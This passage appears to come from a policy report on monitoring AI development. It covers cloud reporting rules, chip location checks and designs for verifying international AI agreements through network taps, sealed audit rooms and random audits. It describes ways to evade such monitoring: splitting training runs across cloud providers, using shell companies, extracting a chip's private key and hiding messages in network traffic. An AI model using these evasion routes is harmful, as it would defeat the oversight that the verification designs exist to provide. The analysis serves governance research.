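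The House has its own proposals, including the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) and Representative Josh Gottheimer's plan for government review. In June 2026, members of both parties also released a draft that would set up a federal framework and temporarily override some state AI laws (Pillsbury 2026). None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027, when its current term ends, will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

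## Monitoring cloud computing and AI chips

American reporting laws and bills mostly require the developer to report, and it may stay silent or lie. But a developer that rents chips also leaves records with its supplier. Tarn's cloud company knows who pays for the machines that train Heron and how many there are, whatever Tarn tells the government. Officials have tried to get this information from cloud companies, and Congress may soon require chip makers to provide some of it.

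### The proposed cloud reporting rule of January 2024

On 29 January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule for American companies that rent out computing power, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The companies would have had to verify every foreign customer's identity, much as banks do, and report certain training runs. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) explains that foreign hackers were renting American machines and moving to new ones before investigators could trace them. Officials feared that hackers would next rent enough chips to train AI models that could automate their attacks.

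Suppose that Tarn is British and rents from an American company. According to the text in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, the company would have had 15 days after learning of a reportable run to tell the department:

- Tarn's name, owners, address, contact and payment details, and the internet addresses from which it connected;
- the estimated number of calculations in the run, its expected start and end dates, and the type of chip;
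- how Tarn protected its model weights, and any incident in the past four years in which someone had got at them without permission.

If a foreign customer had repeatedly used American machines for attacks, the department could also have required cloud companies to restrict or close the account. Tarn would have been exempt if it had been American.

Billing records would have supplied much of this information, but the cloud company would also have had to decide which training runs to report. The proposal covered large models whose abilities could help with cyberattacks, for example by finding software flaws or spreading disinformation, and left the technical conditions to later guidance. A company cannot tell from the size of a training run what the model will be able to do. The same chips could train a model that writes attack code or one that designs proteins, and the company might have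 to read the training data or test the model to know which it was.

The i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, told the department that providers cannot see what customers run on their machines. It wanted providers to be allowed to rely on the customer's word about whether a model qualified. That would have made the rule easy to follow but removed the main advantage of asking the supplier. The group was right that providers cannot judge a model's abilities, but it was less convincing about a model's size, because a company that rents someone 20,000 chips for five months can guess that the customer is training something large.

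The department never finalised the rule. The training reports lost their legal basis when President Trump revoked Biden's order on AI. The identity checks were based on a separate order that Trump signed on 19 January 2021, the day before his first term ended. A March 2026 notice in the Federal Register still lists that order among the government's measures against foreign hackers, so the department could probably revive the checks without the reports.

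Later measures have concentrated on China. The Cloud Security Act, a bill introduced in June 2026, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). In November the Commerce Department issued a rule aimed at Chinese companies that rent advanced chips in other countries because they cannot buy them. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will use its chips to give such customers more computing power than roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a model from 2022. Suppliers must ask foreign data centres about their customers and should treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign.

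The new rule therefore brings back a form of customer check but doesn't require anyone to describe a training run. It may also face the same legal objection as the Fable 5 directive, because the department had asked Congress for power over remote access, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out.

### What a cloud company can see

A customer who encrypts stored files and keeps the key can already stop a cloud company from reading them. Confidential computing extends this protection to data that is being processed.

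1. The processor encrypts the program's working memory with a key that never leaves the chip.
2. When Tarn's training program starts, the processor computes a hash of the code, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code.
3. The processor signs the hash with a private key that belongs to that chip.
4. Tarn's own key server checks the signature and the hash. If both are correct, it sends the key that decrypts the training data and weights inside the sealed area.

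Lu (2025) reports in *Compute Monitoring*, an article in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, that Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offer cloud machines with encrypted memory. The cloud company's staff can switch such a machine off, but if they copy its memory they get ciphertext. Amazon's engineers can maintain these machines only through a small set of commands, none of which gives access to customers' data.

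Tarn's data, code and weights would stay hidden, but to bill Tarn, the cloud company must know how many chips it uses, of what type and for how many hours. From these figures the company can estimate the size of a training run. If Tarn rents 20,000 chips for 150 days, each capable of a million billion calculations a second, and runs them at 40 per cent of full speed, they will do about 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, the threshold in Biden's order and in California's SB 53. The company would have to guess the 40 per cent figure. It would also have to guess that Tarn was training Heron, because the same chips could be used to answer questions from Plover's customers.

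A customer such as Tarn could try to avoid notice by dividing the work among several cloud companies so that each saw only a small job, renting through a shell company, or buying its own chips. The twelve researchers, working with a notebook and an offline computer, would not appear in any billing records until they rented chips to test their method.

### Customers' data and the Fourth Amendment

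Lisa Lu, then a law student at Stanford, argues that the US government may collect most of what a cloud company can already see but would face constitutional obstacles if it forced the company to uncover the rest. Part of her argument concerns the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches by the government but does not restrict private companies. Officials may use what Amazon finds when it searches a customer's files for its own reasons, but if Amazon searches mainly to help the government, it becomes a government agent and the Amendment applies.

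Courts have decided when a company that searches its customers' files is acting as a government agent mainly in cases about child abuse images. In 2020 a federal appeals court held that Google was not a government agent when it scanned customers' files, because the law required it to report any images it found but not to look for them. By the same reasoning, Lu thinks the 2024 proposal would not have made cloud companies government agents, since they had to report only what they knew. A law that required them to search for dangerous training runs would probably make them agents. The largest providers are not known to inspect what their customers train, so they could hardly argue that they would have searched without such a law.

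Even when a company searches by choice, officials may need a warrant to look further than it did. In 2021 another appeals court ruled against the government because an investigator had opened, without a warrant, images that Google's software had flagged but no employee had viewed. Other appeals courts have disagreed. If a cloud company's software flagged Tarn's training run, officials might need a warrant to open the run's data.

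Tarn would also have to show that it reasonably expected privacy. Lu compares encrypting a file to locking a briefcase, which courts have accepted as a sign that the owner expects its contents to stay private. Orin Kerr, a law professor, argued in 2001 that encryption does not create a reasonable expectation of privacy. He thought decrypting a message was much like translating a letter written in a foreign language, which police may do. Lu cites the reply that anyone can learn a foreign language, but nobody can work out a modern key. She also relies on later Supreme Court decisions that protected the contents of mobile phones and records of their locations, partly because such data reveals so much. No court has settled the question for encrypted data in the cloud.

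Under the third-party doctrine, people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to a business. In 1979 the Supreme Court used it to let police collect the numbers a suspect had dialled, because the telephone company recorded them for its own purposes. Lu accepts that records of chips, hours and payments are similar. She thinks encrypted content remains protected, and that the cloud is now so common that using it is less and less of a free choice. Courts disagree about whether customers can give up this protection by accepting terms of service. None of the three big providers says in its terms that it will monitor customers' content for the police.

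The 2024 proposal covered only foreigners, which is a serious problem for this argument. In 1990 the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not apply when American agents searched a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico, because he had no significant ties to the United States. Many foreign customers might therefore have no Fourth Amendment rights to assert, even if their data were stored in the United States. An American laboratory would have a much better claim. But the government could still get a warrant, and courts have allowed inspections without one in a few closely regulated trades, such as vehicle scrapyards. If Congress regulated AI development as closely, officials could argue that the same exception applied.

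### Compelled code as speech

The cloud companies could raise their own First Amendment objection, because the amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as to silence them. Courts usually let the government require a business to disclose undisputed facts if the requirement is not too burdensome. Requiring the companies to disclose the number of chips Tarn rented would pass this test. Requiring them to state that Tarn's model could help hackers might not, because that statement is partly an opinion.

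A cloud company would have to create a way into a sealed processor before it could supply plaintext from it. Lu argues, as Apple did in 2016, that an order to write the necessary code would be compelled speech. Earlier rulings held that source code can be speech. Lu goes further, arguing that the big providers' encryption also expresses their public promises about privacy, so a company forced to build a back door would have to contradict itself. The government would then need to show that its demand was narrowly tailored to a compelling purpose. Lu thinks a way into every customer's data would fail this test, since few customers train dangerous models and those few could add their own encryption.

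Mark Bennett and Kyle Langvardt, whom she cites for the opposing view, argue that code which merely performs a function is not protected speech. Their view seems the better one for a decryption tool. The people who won the earlier cases wanted to publish their code for others to read, whereas a cloud company could keep its tool secret and the government would care only that it worked. If a company could turn a product feature into speech by promoting it, a carmaker could escape a seat belt rule by campaigning against seat belts. CALEA already requires telephone companies to build wiretap connections.

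Lu recommends that governments ask only for objective usage figures, not customers' content. She admits that this could make monitoring less useful, because the figures that are easiest to collect may be a poor measure of danger. They would still be enough to find an undeclared project. An official who saw them would learn that Tarn had been running 20,000 chips since March and could ask Tarn why, but would have to get the test report on Heron from Tarn itself.

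### The Chip Security Act

Lu also suggests that chips could measure and report their own use, so no one would have to look at the customer's data. Congress is close to requiring a simpler measure, a check on each chip's location. American rules restrict sales of advanced chips to China, but smugglers buy them through companies in countries such as Malaysia and relabel them. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* quotes a researcher who says some shipments contain 10,000 chips.

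The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would make chipmakers track their advanced chips and tell the government if they suspected any had reached a banned user, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Companies could track the chips by inspecting data centres, collecting sworn statements or having the chips answer a signal. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), which draws on reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes the signal as the hardest method to evade, and a research centre found it the cheapest.

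A signal check estimates how far away a chip is by timing its reply to a message. A trusted server in a known place sends the message, and the chip replies with proof of its identity, signed with its private key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a server in Kuala Lumpur gets its reply in 4 milliseconds, the chip is within 400 kilometres. A reply from a chip in Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away, would take at least 25 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay a reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but cannot speed it up. The smuggler could disconnect the chip, although the missing replies would raise suspicion, or try to extract its private key and use it on a computer in Malaysia to reply in the chip's place.

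The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 as untested and possibly unworkable. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors it, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could comply. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account. Nvidia sells software that can tell customers which country their chips are in. On 30 November it announced it would make some foreign cloud companies use its tracking technology.

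By then, a criminal investigation into Megaspeed, a Singaporean Nvidia customer suspected of smuggling chips to China, had increased support for the bill. Megaspeed says it obeys export law. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to attach the bill to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but it had not yet voted on this one.

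### Nvidia and the Clipper comparison

China reacted to the proposal almost immediately. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking and American experts' claims that Nvidia could already locate its chips and shut them down remotely, but it published no evidence of a back door. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai has since warned that Washington may want to monitor exported chips throughout their working lives.

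Nvidia denied the allegation. On 5 August its chief security officer, David Reber, published a post titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." He wrote that Nvidia's chips had no such features and should never have them, because hackers would find and exploit any that existed. His main historical example was the Clipper chip. He distinguished these hardware controls from optional software that the owner manages, such as a tool for finding a lost phone.

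Clipper is a poor match for the location check that Congress is considering. The check identifies a chip, as Clipper's serial number did, and shows roughly where it is, but it sends no key and gives nobody a way to read Tarn's data. It also needs no secret store of keys, because the server can verify a chip's signature with a public key, which is useless to a thief. Someone who broke into the tracking system would learn where data centres are, which rivals and foreign armies might want to know, but would not get any model weights.

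Reber also cited flaws that researchers had found in Clipper. The best-known flaw, found by Matt Blaze, threatened the government's ability to wiretap rather than users' secrets. It is therefore stronger evidence that owners may be able to cheat a hardware control than that the control puts them at risk. A smuggler who copied a chip's private key would be cheating the control in much the same way.

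The comparison with Clipper is stronger on trust. Like Clipper, a tracked chip would contain a feature that served the American government, and its buyer could not easily check that the feature did nothing else. Foreign customers' distrust helped defeat Clipper, even though using it was voluntary. China questioned Nvidia when the Chip Security Act was only a bill, which shows how quickly such a proposal can make buyers suspicious. But China's reaction is weak evidence of how buyers would judge a working system, because Beijing also wants its companies to buy Chinese chips.

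The bill does not require a kill switch, and officials could not use the location check to disable a smuggled chip. Foster plans to propose in 2027 that nobody may run an advanced chip without a licence, which the chip would have to verify before it connected. Reber's warning would apply much more directly to that scheme, because lawful data centres could also stop working if the licensing system failed or a hacker took control of it.

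## Inspecting AI projects under an international agreement

A location check shows roughly where a chip is, but not what it is computing. A government can learn more about domestic laboratories through warrants, fines and lawsuits, but these don't work on a rival state. If the United States and China agreed to limit AI training, each would want inspectors in the other's data centres but would fear that the other's inspectors might steal its model weights.

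### Hard drives in Baghdad

In late 2002 and early 2003, with an American-led invasion approaching, Iraq let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) search companies in Baghdad that imported goods for the military. The United States had suggested that certain aluminium tubes were parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Kelley (2023), who was a director of the IAEA's inspections in Iraq at the time, describes the searches in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*.

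Searching computers in the companies' offices was slow, and any employee who helped could see what the inspectors were looking for. A French-led team therefore made two bit-for-bit copies of each hard drive and computed a hash of the contents. It took one copy away to study and left the other with the Iraqi authorities, in a container under an IAEA seal. If Iraq later suspected the inspectors of planting evidence, it could compare the two copies and their hashes.

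This protected Iraq against forged evidence but kept nothing secret from the inspectors, who took every file on the drives, including those unrelated to nuclear work. The hash also could not show that a company had produced all its drives, or that nobody had deleted files before the team arrived. The seal worked only if people respected it. After the invasion, an FBI team found the sealed drives in Baghdad and asked the IAEA what they were. The IAEA said the drives belonged to it and should go back to Vienna, but it never received them.

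The searches cleared Iraq on the points they covered. The tubes were for rockets, and some suspicious ring magnets were for loudspeakers. Iraq had accepted such a broad search because it expected this result and hoped to prevent a war. A laboratory with a valuable model would have much more to lose from letting inspectors copy everything.

### Information barriers

Countries with nuclear weapons could never let inspectors copy everything. In 1996 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began the Trilateral Initiative, a plan for the IAEA to confirm that plutonium from dismantled warheads was not used in new ones. A radiation detector can identify plutonium inside a closed container, but its detailed readings could reveal the warhead's design.

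The solution was an information barrier, a sealed unit that takes the secret measurement and displays only an agreed answer. It would check whether the container held plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade and whether there was more than an agreed amount. Inspectors would see a green or red light for each question. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* mentions two devices built on this principle. One, CIVET, ran jointly written software on hardware simple enough for both sides to examine.

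Trust in the electronics was a serious problem. If the inspectors build the unit, its host will worry that it secretly records the measurement. If the host builds it, the inspectors will worry that the light turns green whatever the unit measures. Cankaya writes that after three decades of work, the only electronics that researchers have made trustworthy to both sides are those with extremely simple chips.

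The Trilateral Initiative ended for political reasons before anyone had to rely on the electronics. Engineers had demonstrated prototypes and lawyers had drafted most of a model agreement, but the new presidents of the United States and Russia showed little interest. In 2002 the parties declared the work complete without having put any plutonium under the scheme.

Inspectors who investigate only a narrow question can also miss something important. In 1999 and 2000, North Korea let American nuclear specialists into an underground complex that the United States suspected held a reactor. They concluded that it did not, but Kelley notes that they could not say what the complex was for.

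### Managed access

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets a member demand a "challenge inspection" of almost any site in another member's territory. Chemical companies and armies have secrets unrelated to banned weapons, so the treaty lets the host limit what inspectors see, an arrangement called managed access. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and allow samples to be tested only for the presence of certain chemicals. It may also ask inspectors to choose a limited number of buildings to enter. But it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it hides has nothing to do with chemical weapons.

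Tarn could treat inspectors in much the same way. It could cover its screens, let them count the chips and open any three cabinets they chose. But inspectors can learn what a chemical plant has been making by sampling a tank, while a chip looks the same whether it is training Heron or answering Plover's customers. Managed access has also been little tested in serious disputes, since no member requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years.

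### Proposals for AI

The simplest proposals for inspecting AI projects would need little new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. Inspectors would see the building and its equipment, and so learn how much computing Tarn could do. They would not see its code, data or weights, so they would not learn what it used the computing for.

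Inspectors could rule out a large training run without reading any code by limiting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips might have fast links inside it but only a slow link to other groups. The group could still answer customers' questions, because text contains little data. Training a large model across many groups would normally require them to exchange huge files of updates, which the slow links would delay. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could build this with minor changes to existing equipment. The limit would be less effective if researchers found ways to train with much less communication, which they are trying to do.

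Scher and Thiergart also discuss how a country could test a rival's model in a sealed processor, which would hide the weights from the testers and the test questions from the developer. The processor would also have to prove that the model was the one the developer used, not a weaker substitute. They judged in 2024 that most of the technical methods they described needed years of development, and that closer physical inspection could often take their place in the meantime.

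*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) combines six layers of verification, so that a cheat who evades one may still be caught by another.

| Layer | What it could reveal | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | What each chip has run | A rival may not trust the maker, and old chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Whether data passing between chips fits the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
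| Power meters and other sensors | Whether the declared work accounts for all the computing | Checking the claims probably needs a separate trusted cluster |
| Whistleblowers | Whatever staff know | Loyal staff may say nothing |
| Interviews | Contradictions between accounts | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Whatever spies and interception can find | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

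Machines would analyse the data from the first three layers confidentially, so that foreign officials received conclusions but no code or weights. The other three layers depend on people and offer less control over what other information gets out, but they are the only ones that governments could use almost immediately. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get round the technical layers until engineers have made substantial progress.

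*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes dividing the work between two places. Equipment in Tarn's data centre would send hashes of Tarn's data to the foreign government. The hashes would reveal nothing readable, but Tarn could not later change its records without being detected. For a check, Tarn would send the original data to a neutral data centre that both countries had built and guarded together. Computers there would compare the data with the hashes, run the agreed tests and release only the results.

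Harack and colleagues judge that countries could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. They think countries can already verify simpler agreements, such as pooling money and chips for a joint project. They expect only limited verification of AI-enabled weapons even after five years, because armies will not let rivals inspect them. No neutral data centre exists. They suggest that engineers might design and install the monitoring equipment in as little as several months, which looks optimistic because nobody has tried it at scale.

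The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes that superhuman AI built with current methods would probably kill everyone, has drafted the most restrictive agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> calculations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> would need approval and monitoring. Countries would move their AI chips into monitored buildings, and a council led by the United States and China would oversee the system. The draft also restricts research into better training methods, which might let someone build a dangerous model with fewer chips. Monitoring chips cannot enforce that restriction, so the draft relies on interviewing researchers, tracking where they work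 and stationing auditors inside high-risk organisations.

### One audit from start to finish

Cankaya, of MIRI, gives the most detailed account of how a technical check might work. Suppose Tarn's country and a rival have agreed to run only approved models in their data centres and not to use them for certain purposes, such as designing weapons. Plover is an approved model, and a customer asks it to summarise a contract.

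1. The question and answer pass through a network tap on the cable into Plover's servers. The tap cannot tell this conversation from other traffic. It cuts the stream of data into pieces and computes a hash of each.
2. The tap sends the hashes to the rival by optical fibre. A glass splitter in the cable also gives Tarn a copy of the signal, so Tarn can compute the hashes itself and confirm that the tap has sent nothing else.
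3. Tarn stores the original data, with a list of what each run of hashes represents.
4. Weeks later, the rival picks this run of hashes at random. It sends its choice over a one-way link to a sealed room inside Tarn's data centre.
5. Tarn supplies the room with the stored conversation, Plover's weights and technical details such as how many requests the chips were handling together.
6. Three small clusters of computers work separately in the room. Tarn's side trusts one, the rival trusts another and a third party trusts the last. Each computes the hashes of the stored conversation and compares them with the ones from that morning.
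7. Each cluster runs Plover again on the customer's question and checks that it gets the same answer. Software, possibly another AI model, then judges whether the agreement allowed this use.
8. If the clusters agree, the room releases a short verdict, which may be no more than the hashes it has checked. Tarn sees the verdict too.

The two comparisons detect different kinds of cheating. If Tarn had replaced the conversation with a harmless one, the hashes would not match. If it had used a secret model and claimed the answer came from Plover, the hashes would match, but the second run would probably produce a different answer.

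A second run can differ from the first even if nobody has cheated. Chips round off numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can slightly change the total and, with it, the word the model outputs. Cankaya addresses this by recording enough about the original run to repeat its arithmetic in the same order. He has demonstrated this with Qwen3 4B, an open model with about 4 billion weights, far smaller than the largest commercial models.

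A few hundred random audits would probably catch widespread cheating. If one answer in a hundred broke the rules, the chance of 300 audits all missing it would be 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5 per cent, however many answers the data centre produced. But if only one answer in 10,000 broke the rules, 300 audits would miss it 97 per cent of the time, and the rival would need about 30,000 audits to reduce that to 5 per cent. Cankaya expects random checks to deter a government that wants to keep its cheating secret, because a single detection would expose it.

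A failed audit does not always prove cheating. If Tarn cannot produce data that matches the hashes, it fails outright. If the second run gives a different answer, the cause may be a false statement by Tarn or a fault in the equipment. Someone would have to investigate, and Cankaya leaves the procedure largely to diplomats. If the clusters' results differ, the room releases nothing. However, a cluster programmed to cheat could produce a different result to send its owner one bit of information. The countries would therefore have to agree on how many faults to tolerate.

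### What engineers have built

Nobody had publicly demonstrated this system as a whole by late 2026. Cankaya calls his design a working draft and asks readers to find its mistakes. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) proposed the design's tap in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

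The tap must also stop Tarn from hiding messages in network traffic. Each connection includes some random numbers, and Tarn could choose those numbers to encode part of a secret result. In the design by Cankaya and colleagues, the tap replaces them with numbers that Tarn and the rival generate together. Each side commits to its contribution before it sees the other's, so neither can control the outcome. Researchers have built a network switch that removes such hidden messages, but it doesn't use the simple, unchangeable circuits that a treaty would probably require.

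A data centre's operator might use spare memory for secret work, so inspectors could ask the operator to prove that it has overwritten the memory. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* reports limited tests of this method on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobbyist computer, and on Nvidia H200 chips. The company estimates that wiping a tray of newer GB200 chips would take 43 minutes, or more than 24 hours if the disks were included.

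A mathematical technique called a zero-knowledge proof could eventually replace the sealed room. Tarn could use one to prove that Plover produced an answer without revealing Plover's weights. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-weight model over about 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words). This is far too slow for checking every answer, but it might be fast enough for a random sample. Most such proofs still reveal the model's overall structure.

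Auditing Heron's training would be much harder than auditing Plover's answers. Chips exchange enormous amounts of data during training, so the tap would have to enclose the whole cluster or handle much faster links. Few people work on these problems. About 40 attended what Cankaya, in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, calls the first workshop on verifying AI treaties.

### Inspectors who spy

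Governments have good reason to suspect inspectors of spying. UNSCOM, the United Nations commission that searched Iraq for banned weapons in the 1990s, let some of its missile inspectors plant sensing devices that had nothing to do with their mandate. American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the commission's work to eavesdrop on Iraq. Kelley writes that the affair damaged UNSCOM's reputation beyond repair, and the UN replaced it with UNMOVIC. He worked for the IAEA, which ran its own inspections, and he considers its conduct better than UNSCOM's.

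Cankaya's design would make this kind of spying harder, because Tarn could watch every signal the rival's machines sent. A spy could still use a hidden transmitter, or send a message through radio waves or the power supply. Cankaya thinks limiting such leaks to less than about a kilobit (a thousand bits) per second is more realistic than eliminating them. At that speed, a spy would need about 500 years to steal a two-terabyte model, but only 80 seconds to steal a ten-kilobyte memo describing a new training method. The sealed room would therefore need much stricter protection than the rest of the data centre, and he warns that a leak of even a few bits from it could matter.

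The choice of building affects this risk. Cankaya prefers a room inside each data centre because Tarn's data would never leave, even in encrypted form, but the countries would then have to guard many rooms. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral centre, which would let the countries concentrate their guards in one place, but that place would handle secrets from every laboratory.

Even honest reports can reveal more than intended. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that a series of simple compliance reports might show how often a laboratory runs experiments. A rival could combine the reports with satellite images, electricity use and job advertisements, and analyse them again years later with better AI. A country that fears this will share less, which leaves its rival less certain and more likely to demand further access.

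People, not machines, must decide how much uncertainty is acceptable. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley describes both figures as political judgements. The two sides also disagreed on other points, and the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests, which most needed inspectors. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects to calling any such verification system "trustless", because each side must still trust the initial count of chips, the monitoring equipment and the people who settle disputes.

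### Small hidden projects

The audit covers only data centres that inspectors know about. Cankaya and colleagues do not include the search for secret ones in their design, and Baker and colleagues concentrate on projects that use thousands of chips for months. A plan that Friedman criticises aims to cover about 99 per cent of the world's AI computing power. If the world had ten million advanced chips, the remaining 1 per cent would be 100,000, five times as many as Tarn used for Heron.

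MIRI's lower limits would require inspectors to find much smaller projects. With chips like Tarn's, a thousand chips would reach the banned level of 10<sup>24</sup> calculations in about a month. Ten chips, which would fit in a cupboard, would reach the monitored level in the same time. Models trained below the limit would also become more capable each year as training methods improved. Scher and colleagues give this as a reason for setting the limits low and for restricting research.

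Ordinary records can help inspectors find a hidden project. In Iraq, some of the best information came from the nuclear programme's safety department, which had arranged fire protection for every site and so had to know where they all were. An auditor at Tarn might learn more from the building manager's list of locked rooms than from the network. But inspectors would probably still need one of the twelve researchers to tell them where Tarn's notebook is.

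### Monitoring researchers

MIRI's draft treaty would let an international agency interview people who had worked on restricted research and people now working in related fields. The agency could also monitor former researchers' jobs and whereabouts. National authorities would keep in contact with researchers and punish those who broke the ban. The agency would report what it learned to the council led by the United States and China, keeping as much sensitive information confidential as possible.

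The case for watching people is that few have the important knowledge, and it may exist only in their heads. In 2025 David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, said he would trust fewer than 150 people to build a leading model with a huge budget. If a dozen of them left their jobs in the same month and moved to the same town, that would be better evidence of a secret AI project than any power meter reading. But "related fields" could include thousands more people, such as chip designers and statisticians, most of whom would never have done anything wrong.

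Managed access protects an organisation's secrets but does little to protect its employees' privacy. An interviewer can keep to questions agreed in advance, but tracking a researcher's movements also reveals which doctor, church or political meeting the researcher visits. A government could use these records against a critic, or against a whistleblower who had told inspectors that the government was cheating. Baker and colleagues warn that better lie detectors could also be abused, and want whistleblower programmes to be confidential and narrow in scope.

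Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would create some risk of authoritarian control, but think the risk is smaller than on the present course. This judgement depends heavily on how likely they think an AI catastrophe is, and someone who thinks one much less likely would have little reason to accept such surveillance. A milder rule could require former researchers to report only a change of employer. That would probably have alerted inspectors to the dozen people in the same town without recording where they went in the evenings.

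## Destroying weapon plans: South Africa, Iraq, Libya and the Tinner files

Inspectors who find a banned project may order its owners to destroy the plans, and must then find out whether anyone kept a copy. Most of the experience with this comes from nuclear weapons. South Africa is the most favourable case, because it gave up its bombs by choice and helped the inspectors.

In February 1990 President F. W. de Klerk told a committee of officials to dismantle South Africa's six finished bombs and a partly built seventh, and to destroy the designs. The committee worked in secret. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, a reference website, drivers moved the uranium at night, and workers cleaned the bomb workshop so thoroughly that the government could have denied the programme had ever existed. Officials had shredded most of the classified documents by the time de Klerk revealed the programme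 on 24 March 1993.

### Counting South Africa's uranium

South Africa joined the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in July 1991 and gave the IAEA a list of its nuclear material that October. Such a list is correct if everything on it exists as described, and complete if it leaves nothing out. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a collection of inspectors' recollections published by the American national laboratory PNNL, one participant remembers IAEA staff choosing the words "correct" and "complete" after a long argument over whether "correct" implied "complete". They had recently learned in Iraq that a country could run a secret programme elsewhere while inspectors regularly visited its declared sites.

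Inspectors can test whether a list of uranium is complete because an enrichment plant only separates uranium, without creating or destroying any. About 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind a bomb needs, so 1,000 kilograms contain about 7 kilograms of it. If 0.3 per cent of the plant's waste is still uranium-235, the plant could have made about 4.5 kilograms of bomb material that is 90 per cent uranium-235 from that amount. If the owners can show only 3 kilograms, they must explain where the rest went.

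The real calculation covered 15 years of production and was possible only because the plant's staff had broken their own rules by keeping the old operating records. Inspectors reworked the figures with hand calculators. The FBI and agencies from other countries dated samples of the paper and ink, and their results agreed. One inspector had never doubted the records, because each record keeper had habits that he thought nobody could fake. Thousands of waste drums stood on a hill full of cobras, and the team also had to estimate how much uranium they contained.

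The IAEA kept its figures confidential, but the Nuclear Weapon Archive puts the stock of weapons-grade uranium at about 400 kilograms and the cores of the seven weapons at about 390. Each weapon therefore used about 56 kilograms, so an undeclared eighth would have left a large shortfall in the plant's accounts.

Checking the bombs themselves was harder, since they no longer existed. Some parts had survived, along with lists showing which numbered part belonged to which bomb. The lists were in Afrikaans, and South Africa let only two inspectors see them: the team's leader, Dimitri Perricos, and a Norwegian who could follow the language. They spent about four days in a vault matching parts to lists. Inspectors also questioned staff, visited every site they asked to see, and had the test shafts in the Kalahari desert filled with sand and cement.

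South Africa did not let the inspectors ask about the military systems that would have delivered the bombs, or about foreign suppliers of material and information. Kelley, the weapons engineer on the visits, thought both limits were reasonable and found that they did not hinder the inspections. That seems right for the uranium, but the limit on questions about suppliers meant that the inspectors could not ask whether a supplier abroad had copies of any designs.

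When Perricos had finished with the lists, his team trucked the programme's remaining papers into the desert and burned them. He recalled that even then, no one could guarantee that there were no other records.

The IAEA understood the broad outline within six months and had verified the original list of material by 1995. It did not formally conclude until 2010 that all the nuclear material in the country was in peaceful use or otherwise accounted for, and analysing some of the waste took until 2012. Meanwhile, it had lost its own files on the day-to-day inspection work. Some of them turned up in 2008, but someone shredded them. Perricos had kept detailed notes so that the check could be repeated, but he does not know what became of them.

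### Why nobody can count paper

Inspectors cannot account for copies of a plan as they account for uranium, because copying a drawing uses up nothing that they could later find missing and leaves the original looking the same. They can count the pages they receive and watch them burn, but to know that no other copies exist, they must rely on people's word, logs of who made copies, or searches.

This went wrong with South Africa's other secret weapons programme, Project Coast, which had developed chemical and biological weapons in the 1980s. The government closed it without any international check. Officials had the technical files copied onto computer disks in the early 1990s and believed the paper originals were gone. In January 1997 police arrested the programme's former head, an army doctor called Wouter Basson, in a drugs investigation, and found trunks full of Project Coast documents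 at an associate's house.

The trunks were discovered because of a crime unrelated to the weapons, and an audit of the programme's chemicals would not have found them.

### Iraq's destruction without witnesses

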